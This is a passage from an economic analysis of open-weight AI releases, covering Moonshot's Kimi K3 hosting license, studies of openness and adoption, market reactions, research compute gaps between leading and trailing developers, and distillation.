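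Hosts paid nothing for earlier Kimi models, but under the K3 license nearly all of them need an agreement with Moonshot AI. Moonshot defines hosting as giving customers access to the model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. A company that builds K3 into particular features of its own product is not a host and owes nothing, though very large products must still display the model's name, as under the K2 license. A company that only relays requests to a host does not count as one either. This may explain how K3 appeared in Microsoft's model catalog before Microsoft and Moonshot had a deal. Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* page lists it as a non-Microsoft product that another company, Fireworks, runs.

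K3's license does not set a rate. Reuters reported on 26 August that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 on their clouds. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not settled how to split the revenue, what data Moonshot could see or how to check the number of tokens sold. Some smaller cloud platforms had already signed similar revenue-sharing agreements, and the Chinese company Chinasoft announced one in July, but the rates they pay are not public.

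At the full 30%, Moonshot would earn $4.50 from each million output tokens that a host sold for $15, with no serving costs. Suppose that serving those tokens costs $9, an invented figure, so that Moonshot would make $6 by selling them itself. Moonshot would then lose $1.50 per million tokens when an existing customer moved to a host, and gain $4.50 when a host sold to someone who would never have been Moonshot's customer. It would gain overall if more than a quarter of the hosts' sales were to such new customers. Under the old license, Moonshot earned nothing from hosts' sales to new customers and would have lost $6 on every million tokens that an existing customer moved to a host.

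Moonshot does even better financially when it has customers waiting. A customer who leaves for another host frees capacity for the next person in the queue, so Moonshot loses nothing and also collects $4.50. July 2026 was about the cheapest time for it to release the weights.

Hosts do less well. With the same invented costs, a host that pays Moonshot $4.50 and spends $9 on serving keeps $1.50, so it has little room to cut its price. Without the payment, it could cut its price to nearly $9. Wallstreetcn found that hosts with different hardware and costs nearly all charged about as much as Moonshot, with DigitalOcean and a few others slightly lower. It found no evidence that Moonshot had set their prices. Revenue sharing would help explain the similar prices, but so would hosts copying the official price while demand was high.

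Collecting a share of a cloud host's revenue may be harder than agreeing on the percentage. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the host has a reason to undercount tokens, because it pays the developer based on its own count.

The contracts also create a political risk. Previously, an American host could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, an export control expert and former Biden administration official, who argues that courts might treat such a download as an exempt transfer of information. A contract is clearly a transaction, which the US government has more power to block. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. American officials accuse the company of copying from Fable and acquiring Nvidia chips illegally.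 Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation. A blacklisting could end the payments from American hosts, though they would still have the weights.

### Programmers, recruits and investors

Moonshot gained mainly attention from its releases before it started charging hosts. Interconnected reports that the first Kimi model was closed, and that the company opened later ones because the response was so poor. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found these models good and cheap for writing code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that founder Yang Zhilin, in a letter to employees, credited the open K2 Thinking model with an almost fourfold rise in overseas revenue. But the models were also improving, and a closed model of the same quality might have sold well too.

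*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) makes a much bigger claim for indirect returns like these. Luong, an analyst at a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a digital feedback loop and a physical one. In the digital loop, cheap open models spread widely, outsiders adapt and improve them, and the improvements attract more users. In the physical loop, Chinese factories and robot makers put small models to work. This generates data that nobody could collect from the web, and that data improves the models.

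There is good evidence that open models spread and that outsiders adapt them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025, and by the end of the year developers had posted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The evidence that the original developer benefits is much weaker, and Luong's own examples suggest that its competitors do. Alibaba paid to train the Qwen models, but DeepSeek built one version of R1 on a Qwen model and says this version can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, adapted another Qwen model to caption videos, and the result became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025.

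Which Chinese company gains hardly matters for Luong's main question, which is whether China gains, but it matters a great deal to Alibaba. In the race game, these examples are spillovers to rivals, and Alibaba gains from them only to the extent that it can learn from what those rivals publish in turn.

The physical loop has a similar problem, because a factory that runs an open model on its own machines keeps the data unless it chooses to share it. With a closed service, every request passes through the developer's computers, and the developer can learn from those requests as far as its contracts and the law allow. Releasing a model may therefore reduce the data its developer receives. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where camera data helped AI improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved the factory more than 1 million renminbi (about $140,000) a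 year, but does not trace the data back to any model's developer.

Download counts make the loop look stronger than it is. Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba's open models passed 3 billion downloads in six months. That is more than 16 million a day, so automated systems must account for most of them. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, and a program that fetches a model each time it starts can add thousands of downloads without adding a user. The count can also be far too low, because a cloud company may download K3 once and serve it to a million people. Small models that run on ordinary computers therefore dominate the rankings, while a model as large as K3 gets few downloads however much people use it.

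Derivatives are better evidence, because someone has to make them. But Luong's figures include blends of existing models and copies only compressed to run on cheaper hardware. They also leave out the models that companies adapt and keep private, which may well include the most valuable work. Rai reports that Qwen's derivatives had passed 300,000 by August 2026. None of these numbers shows how many people use the models, whether they pay anyone, or whether Alibaba's next model is better as a result.

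Open release plausibly helps a developer recruit, but nobody has measured the effect well. Luong argues that popular open models help new companies attract talent, capital and customers, which fits Moonshot's history. Skilled people are worth a lot. Nvidia paid $6 billion for Poolside's technology and also hired engineers from the company. If the whole sum had been for those engineers, it would have come to just under $60 million each. The true figure is surely lower, because Nvidia also got the technology, but even a few good recruits could be worth much of what a small developer gives up in fees.

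A funding round valued Moonshot at over $30 billion in July 2026, according to Stanciuc. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported that by early September investors were valuing it at $50 billion, and that it had filed confidentially to raise $3 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange. A higher valuation makes training cheaper to finance. To raise $3 billion, a company worth $30 billion after the sale gives up a 10% stake, and one worth $50 billion gives up 6%.

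It is unclear how much of this Moonshot owes to openness. Investors were already offering more than $30 billion before it published K3's weights, though they knew it planned to. The later rise may reflect the release, the strength of the model, the queue of paying customers or the prospect of payments from hosts. Investment also differs from earnings, because shareholders expect Moonshot to eventually earn more than they put in.

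### Estimating the payoff

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to separate the short-term returns to openness from the long-term ones. They estimate that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs, and conclude that developers open their models mainly for later gains. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how they inferred the costs.

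One study covered 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. For each month, it counted the developers who built on each model on Hugging Face. It also gave each model an openness score from 0 to 1, the average of its marks for weights, license, training data, architecture, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running. Every model got full marks for weights, so the study compares more open releases with less open ones. It cannot show directly what a company would gain or lose by releasing a model it now keeps closed.

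The first step was to estimate how openness affects adoption. Jamison and Yu found that it helps weak models most:

- Effect of openness on adoption = 6.45 − 14.92 × model quality.

Quality is scored from 0 to 1. For a typical model in the sample, with a quality score of 0.17, raising the openness score by 0.1 increases the ratio of the model's share to the share of developers who choose none of the models by almost half. The effect falls to zero at a quality score of 0.43, above which more openness is associated with less adoption. The authors suggest that strong models benefit less from being easy to modify because they are often too large for outsiders to run themselves. If the same held for K3, Moonshot would lose few users because of its restrictive license, though K3 is well outside the range of their data.

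Jamison and Yu then estimated whether wider adoption leads to a better next model, the part of the feedback loop that downloads cannot show. Having a hundred more developers build on a model was associated with a gain of about 0.05 in its successor's quality score. They call this substantial, but the average model in this part of the data had only 24 such developers, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.012, or 5% of the average quality score. The estimate rests on 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant. It also may not reflect cause and effect, since a company investing heavily may produce a popular model and then a much better one even if it learns nothing from its users.

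The last step puts a value on these effects. A company that maximizes profit should open its model up to the point where a little more openness costs as much as it brings in:

- Cost of a little more openness = value of the extra adopters now + value of a better model later.

Jamison and Yu had no data on the cost, so they first assumed that each extra adopter was worth 2.5 in their model's units. They then found the costs that would best explain the companies' choices if the companies cared only about the present. Keeping those costs fixed, they estimated the value of an adopter again and got 0.03, about one-eightieth of what they had assumed, so later gains had to account for most of the cost.

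The two values disagree, and the paper reports that repeating the procedure to bring them together gives unstable results. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changed the numbers a lot, but the short-term value always came out far below the starting assumption. The paper also acknowledges that present and future benefits move closely together in the data, so they are hard to tell apart. And if a company publishes models for reasons the equation omits, such as government encouragement, the effect of that motive may be counted as future benefit. The finding that quick returns do not explain openness is therefore more believable than any particular split between present and future benefits.

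When Jamison and Yu estimated the short-term value separately for each company, only Alibaba's was clearly above zero, at 0.62. DeepSeek's was 0.38, but its margin of error was wide enough to include Alibaba's figure, so the study does not show that DeepSeek earns less per adopter. Meta's and Mistral's were close to zero. Despite the result for Alibaba, the insider who told the Financial Times that open source did nothing for the cloud business may still be right. Jamison and Yu inferred their figure from how open the Qwen models were and how many developers built on them, not from Alibaba's revenue.

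## Whether rivals can copy the strategy

Any company that has a model can release it openly, since that takes little more than choosing a license and uploading a file. Gaining what Moonshot gained from Kimi K3 is harder, because a rival needs a model close enough to the frontier that people want it, and some way to earn money when they use it.

Four companies have given away a model that was within six months of the closed frontier. Raschka measured how far behind major open models were on the day their weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

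Rivals can evidently catch up much more easily in programming than in science. Ergo came out only 27 days after K3.1 Pro. In the results that Amazon (2026) published with it, Ergo solved 74.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a programming test, slightly behind K3.1 Pro (77.9%) but ahead of two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench Science, however, Ergo scored 21.3%, K3.1 Pro 35.7% and Astra 67.9%. The other five open models in Amazon's comparison all scored below 6% on that test.

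Amazon can also profit from Ergo by selling access to the model through its cloud. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes a limited preview of a faster version that runs on Amazon's own chips. Amazon says it produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with more than 400 for the standard version. Customers can run the weights anywhere, but they have to buy access from Amazon to get that speed.

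Ergo may also help Amazon in its dealings with Moonshot. In August, Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of what Amazon earned from K3, and Amazon now has a fairly similar model on which it owes Moonshot nothing. A rival's open model can reduce what Moonshot earns from hosts even if none of Moonshot's own customers leave.

### What leaders give away

OpenAI copied the strategy after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. That month, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy*. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August. Altman said that Chinese open models had influenced the decision, and that otherwise the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models", according to The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's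 AI surge*.

The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which some laptops have. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) puts the larger model about level with o4-mini on tests of reasoning. According to *gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open weights models since GPT-2*, gpt-oss did not match o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had launched with o4-mini in April. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which left the open model about a generation behind the company's best closed one.

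OpenAI also gave away little of its technology. The analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that OpenAI had built gpt-oss only from publicly known components (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). OpenAI had good reason to do so, since anyone who downloads a model can see how its network fits together. OpenAI says it did use its most advanced training techniques, which the weights do not reveal.

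Customers OpenAI could hardly have served before gain the most from gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* mentions governments whose data cannot leave the country. OpenAI still recommends its paid service to customers who want images, built-in tools or close integration with its platform, and gpt-oss handles only text. Some customers who were paying for o4-mini presumably switched to gpt-oss on a cheaper host, but OpenAI risked much less income than it would have by publishing o3.

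Google has a similar arrangement with Gemma, a family of small open models that it builds from the same research as its closed flagships. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists Gemma with gpt-oss among the American open models that followed R1. But Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, eleven months before R1, so R1 cannot have originally prompted them. By April 2025, an analyst at the research firm IDC had told Tech Brew that Gemma was one of the open models putting pressure on OpenAI. Leading developers apparently respond to one another as well as to the companies that trail them.

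Even if a leader's open model is weaker than the one it sells, it makes it harder for trailing developers to attract users, because their own free models have to beat it. Suppose a leader sells a model that scores 100 and gives away one that scores 80. A trailing developer will attract few users with a free model that scores 75, but one that scores 90 would be the best free model available. The leader could beat it only by giving away a model that scores above 90, and many of its customers would then stop paying for the one that scores 100.

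Publishing such a model would therefore cost the leader far more than it would cost a company with few sales to lose. This protects Moonshot against OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less against Amazon, which can earn money by renting out the computers that Ergo runs on.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result mathematically and gives Google's weaker open models as an example. In its game, a developer chooses how open to make its model, a specialist company then improves the model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. As the model becomes more open, the developer can charge less for it and depends more on gains in reputation. A weak model needs the specialist's improvements to earn much, so the developer opens it partway to make those improvements cheaper. A strong model sells well without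 them, so the developer keeps it closed.

Part of this result comes from Qiu and colleagues' assumption that opening a better model costs more, for instance because it needs more safety work. Without that assumption, the developer of a very strong model would keep it closed only if its share of the revenue were worth more than the gain in reputation and the savings on hosting. That is probably true of OpenAI, but it wouldn't be true of every developer with a strong model.

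### How open a leader wants to be

A leader can also help customers adapt its model without giving it away. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (revised November 2026) analyzes this choice. In the paper, openness includes documentation, tools and license terms as well as weights, so a company that sells access to a closed model can still be more or less open.

The game has three players and two periods. In the first period, an incumbent is the only supplier and chooses how open to be and whether to charge a high or low fee. A customer then adapts the incumbent's AI model for its own product. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing AI model at the low fee, and the customer either stays with the incumbent or switches.

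Openness makes adaptation cheaper, so the customer does more of it and the product attracts more use:

- Use in period 1 = (1 + openness) × (customer's revenue per unit of use − fee) ÷ (2 × cost of adapting).

This creates two kinds of knowledge. The customer's engineers learn the strengths and faults of the incumbent's model, which makes it cheaper to continue with. The paper calls this a data flywheel, although the incumbent's model itself does not improve. Meanwhile, the tools and technical details that the incumbent has published also make the entrant's model easier to adopt. If both suppliers charge the low fee in the second period, the comparison is simple:

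- The customer stays if *k* × use in period 1 is at least as large as openness in period 1.

Here *k* is how much the customer learns from each unit of use. The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. It can **harvest**, charging the high fee with full openness and letting the customer leave afterward. It can **defend**, charging the high fee but limiting openness enough to keep the customer. Or it can **dominate**, charging the low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it, which lets the incumbent be more open without losing the customer.

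One of the paper's figures uses revenue of 5 per unit, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, an adaptation cost of 1 and a maximum openness of 1.5. With these values, the incumbent earns the following total profit over the two periods.

| Learning (*k*) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.21 | 7.8 | **8.1** | 7.5 | 0.36 |
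| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | **9.0** | 1.29 |

In the middle row, first-period use is about 3.1 with full openness and the high fee. Multiplying that by 0.21 gives 0.66, well below the openness of 1.5, so the customer leaves. If the incumbent cuts its openness to 0.36, use falls to 1.7, and 0.21 × 1.7 is just enough to keep the customer. The incumbent's first-period income drops from 7.8 to 4.2, but it earns another 3.8 in the second period.

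As learning gets stronger, the incumbent therefore becomes less open and then more open again. A trailing developer cannot count on leaders to stay secretive, because a leader whose customers have learned a lot about its model can afford to share a good deal. But matching a fully open rival would still be costly. In the bottom row, a fully open incumbent would lose the customer in the second period, and its profit would fall from 9.0 to 7.8. It would also go back to the high fee, and use in the first period would fall from 5.1 to 3.1 despite the greater openness.

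The paper assumes that the models are similar enough in capability for fees, openness and experience to decide the customer's choice. Its results therefore apply to a leader whose rivals have nearly caught up, and have little bearing on one with a large lead. The paper also assumes that the customer considers only its profit in the current period. Real companies often worry about depending on one supplier, and a company that foresaw the problem might deliberately learn less about any single model. In one extension, what the customer has learned is also partly useful with the entrant's model, which makes it harder for the incumbent to keep the customer.

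The assumption I find least convincing is that the incumbent can charge the high fee even when it is fully open. If anyone may download and host the weights, another host can undercut that fee. Harvesting would be difficult with an Apache 2.0 model and easier with K3, whose license gives Moonshot some control over what hosts pay.

### What one release does to other trailing developers

Other trailing developers have little income to protect, so they can copy the open release strategy more freely than leaders can. They also compete for the same users and appear to be each other's biggest threat.

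Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared how share prices moved around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Each figure is the change in closing price from the first day of the period to the last.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
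| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu | no figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |

The market fell by nearly the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025 the heaviest losses were among suppliers of computing power. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported that training the underlying model cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and later analyses questioned DeepSeek's claims. Still, if good models were going to be that cheap, companies might need fewer chips.

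K3 was expensive by comparison and brought no such news. In July 2026 the shares that fell the most were those of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model on the Artificial Analysis index until K3 appeared. GLM-5.2 was still far cheaper, costing $712 to run through all of the index's tests compared with $2,437 for K3, and it produced tokens more than five times as quickly. If K3 caused the fall in Zhipu's shares, investors must have put a high value on having the best open model.

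Taboga does not claim that the releases caused the losses. Both periods fell in an earnings season, when companies report their results. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies in general, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga did not try to separate these influences from the effect of the releases. Other news could have deepened the losses or partly offset them, so the figures do not give even an upper limit on K3's effect. The choice of dates also involved judgment. R1 came out on 20 January, but Taboga starts measuring on the 24th because market commentary placed the reaction then.

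The comparison has other weaknesses. There are no prices for Zhipu and MiniMax from January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt them as much as K3 apparently did. The first period includes a weekend, so it covers only one day of trading, while the second covers two. Moonshot also did not publish K3's weights until 27 July, ten days after the second period ended. Investors knew the weights were coming, but a closed model of the same quality might have hurt Zhipu nearly as much.

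OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so Taboga used futures contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. OpenAI's fell by 5.0% and Anthropic's by 1.8% in July 2026. Such contracts may have few traders, so their prices are a poor guide, but the drops were small compared with Zhipu's. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish models but have other large businesses, lost very little. The pattern fits Taboga's view that a new open model does the most damage to companies with little to sell besides a similar model.

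*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* covers many more releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and August 2025. Its main measure is the yield on US government bonds, the annual return investors get at the current price. From 15 trading days before a closed release to 15 days after, the yield on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to its trend. It rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open releases. Whether a model was open mattered more than its score or its distance from the frontier, and Chinese open releases did not differ meaningfully from others.

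Investors may therefore expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, possibly because a free model leads many more companies to invest in AI, which raises the demand for borrowing. But bond yields can't show which AI developers gain or lose, and the study's results on share prices are inconclusive. In 2023 and 2024, the shares of large American technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Over the whole period, the difference for the S&P 500 disappeared, and for Google and Amazon it became slightly positive.

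The bond results need some caution too. The 47 windows overlap heavily, totaling 1,457 trading days in a period that had only about 700. The method handles the overlap by assuming that the effects of different releases add together. The sample also excludes Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, so the results neither confirm nor contradict Taboga's finding about them.

Whatever caused Zhipu's loss, the company had a new model, GLM 5.3, by 21 August. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's K3 could both do much of the coding and agent work from which Anthropic had made its money. Moonshot's advantage over Zhipu had lasted about five weeks.

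### Faster releases, lower prices and borrowed methods

Leaders can take users back from an open model without releasing weights themselves, by bringing out a better closed model. Taboga recounts that within days of K3's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 and topped the Artificial Analysis index. Google also released several models, including the fast Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators suspect that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such occasions, but Taboga found no public evidence of this.

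Anthropic certainly didn't train Opus 5 in a few days, so K3 can have influenced only the launch date. Either way, an open model that comes close to the frontier, like Moonshot's K3, soon falls behind again when leaders release new models this often. OpenAI, for example, introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

Leaders can also compete on price. OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at one-fifth of the price per token. It did not present this as a response to open models, and competition from Anthropic and Google would be enough to explain the price. But a cheap closed model removes one of the main reasons to choose an open one. Cloutier and colleagues describe widespread fear that open models will turn AI models into a commodity that customers buy mainly on price, which would be disastrous for the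 leaders' profit margins.

The gap in what customers pay can be smaller than the gap in token prices. K3's output tokens cost half as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about 130 million of them on the Artificial Analysis tests, roughly twice the median for other models. Running the tests with K3 therefore cost only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could have closed that gap by cutting its prices by 29%. For the invented leader with $20 billion in sales, such a cut would cost about $6 billion a year if customers bought no more than before. The leader would lose about as much by releasing its model, and unlike a price cut, releasing the weights could not be reversed later.

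A leader gives up even less by borrowing published methods. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 in a peer-reviewed article, and any competitor can use the ideas in a closed model without sharing anything in return. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, keeps track of word order with rotary position embedding, a technique that researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology published in 2021. OpenAI disclosed this only because gpt-oss is an open model. Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-5 or Claude in the same way, so they don't know how much DeepSeek's work has contributed to either.

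### Barney's conditions

Releasing a model openly meets Barney's conditions little better than the published weights do. It can be valuable to a developer with few sales to lose, but it is not rare, since Amazon's comparison alone includes seven open models.

Open release also fails the condition of having no substitutes. A company that wants users can instead cut its prices, bring out a better closed model or make its service easier to adapt. None of these gives a bank or a government full control over the model, but most customers can probably do without that.

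Another trailing developer with a good model can easily copy open release, and Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all done it repeatedly. A leader can easily release an old or small model, but releasing its best one would be very expensive because it would lose sales. That potential loss is the only real barrier to copying, and the trailing developer does not control it. The barrier also weakens as the trailing developer succeeds. If Moonshot's income grew from $0.3 billion to several billion dollars, it would have nearly as much reason as OpenAI to keep its next model closed.

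## How compute and research spending limit catching up

A trailing developer may lose few sales by giving a model away, but it still has to pay for the research behind its next one. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI. A trailing developer can make up part of this difference by learning from the leaders, and it can do most of that learning without publishing anything of its own.

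### What research compute buys

The training run that produces a finished model comes after a long series of experiments. Researchers test ideas on small models and then on larger ones, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. They also use compute to generate training data and to train models that their company never releases.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies divided their spending on research compute. The dollar figures in the last two rows are calculated from the estimated percentages.

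| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 – September 2025 | July 2024 – June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Everything else | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their totals when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI's total comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Denain and Wu calculated what the Chinese companies' final runs cost:

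- Cost of a run = operations in the run ÷ operations one chip performs in an hour × hourly price of a chip.

Training Z.ai's GLM-4.6, for example, took about 4.4 trillion trillion operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. The Nvidia H800 chip can perform at most 989 trillion a second, and training uses only part of that. If it uses 25%, and a chip costs $2 an hour, the run takes 4.9 million chip-hours and costs about $10 million. Denain and Wu consider usage of 15% to 35% and hourly prices of $1.50 to $3.00 plausible, which puts the cost between $5 million and $25 million.

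Even with errors that large, OpenAI's spending lead was clearly wider outside final runs. It spent 15 to 18 times as much as each of the smaller companies on final runs, but 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. A trailing developer is therefore probably furthest behind in experiments. The gap in actual computing may be somewhat smaller than the gap in spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

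A company that can see what worked for the leaders should need fewer experiments of its own, so final training runs should take a larger share of its budget. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Much of MiniMax's share also comes from a video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%, which is a little too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Three companies are too few to show whether followers generally spend a larger share on final runs.

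### Ten to one

Epoch AI also compiled wider accounts for Anthropic and the two Chinese companies, shown here in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other costs | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

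Anthropic's figures are the least certain because they come from press reports of its own projections. The figure here for MiniMax's research compute covers three quarters but is almost the same as Denain and Wu's estimate for four, so at least one of the two must be inaccurate.

At these rates, Anthropic was spending about 11 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax. Ten to one is a fair round figure for the gap, though it understates the gap with MiniMax.

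Epoch AI judges any method of catching up by whether it helps the trailing developer more than the leader. Suppose a new technique lets a developer do three times as much with each chip. If only the trailing developer has it, a gap of 10:1 shrinks to 3.3:1. If both have it, the gap stays at 10:1. If it triples the trailing developer's efficiency but only doubles the leader's, the gap shrinks to 6.7:1.

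Open release could ease the shortage directly, since a developer can use more of its own computers for research if other companies run its model. In 2025, Z.ai would have gained only 5% more research compute by moving all its serving compute to research, and MiniMax would have gained 27%. Moonshot, which had to turn customers away in July 2026, probably had more to gain.

### Inventing methods and copying them

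A company with few chips has a strong reason to look for methods that save compute. It can also take more risks, because a failed experiment wastes less compute when training runs are small. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, and group relative policy optimization, a way to train a model by trial and error that uses less compute.

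Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that trailing developers invent faster than leaders. Testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some inventions, such as the Transformer network design behind today's language models, help more in larger training runs. Leaders can also pay more. Junior researchers earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI produced many of the field's most important advances, including the Transformer language model and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

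When a trailing developer does find something valuable, releasing its model may give the advantage away. If a new design cuts the gap from 10:1 to 3.3:1 and the leaders adopt it, the gap goes back to 10:1. Training methods are easier to keep secret, but DeepSeek published its own.

Copying is cheaper than inventing, partly because the copier already knows it can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

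Cloutier and colleagues found that in each new era of AI, open models take about half as long to catch up as in the previous one. They picked a few tests for each era, combined the scores, and timed how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era. For reasoning models, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. For agents, which carry out long tasks such as programming, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

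The halving is based on only three eras, and the choice of tests and models involved judgment. The leaders had also already improved on Opus 4.5 by the time Moonshot caught up with it. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, so they would have released about three more in that time.

A developer that understood a new model perfectly on the day it came out would still need perhaps three months to train a copy. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days after the closed model it matched. Moonshot had therefore probably begun training before that model came out, and cannot simply have copied it.

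Leaders also copy trailing developers by reading their papers, examining their weights and hiring their researchers. Epoch AI concludes that borrowing ideas does not favor trailing developers nearly enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute. MiniMax and Z.ai evidently still had to run many experiments of their own.

### Learning from a leader's answers

Distillation does much better on Epoch AI's test, because leaders have no stronger model to learn from. They do distill their own models into smaller ones, but this makes serving cheaper and doesn't advance the frontier.

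DeepSeek provided some of the best evidence that training on another model's outputs can save compute when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of R1. On MATH, a mathematics test, the resulting models did as well as ordinary models that had used perhaps a hundred times as much compute in pre-training, the main stage of training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they matched ordinary models that had used only several times as much.

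Distillation also transfers some abilities to small models much better than others. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH and 71.5% on GPQA. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing gets about 25%. A developer that judged distillation by mathematics alone would greatly overestimate how much ability it transfers.

Broader sets of tests suggest a smaller gain from distillation. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was only one part of its training. People comparing answers preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but the smaller model does much worse on some tests, especially those that require knowing many facts. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it.

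In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Denain and Wu note that MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, and about 4 billion are enough to distill R1.

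Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders cannot check its account records. But there is independent evidence that the practice is common. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. This evidence makes the accusations more believable but does not prove what any one company did.

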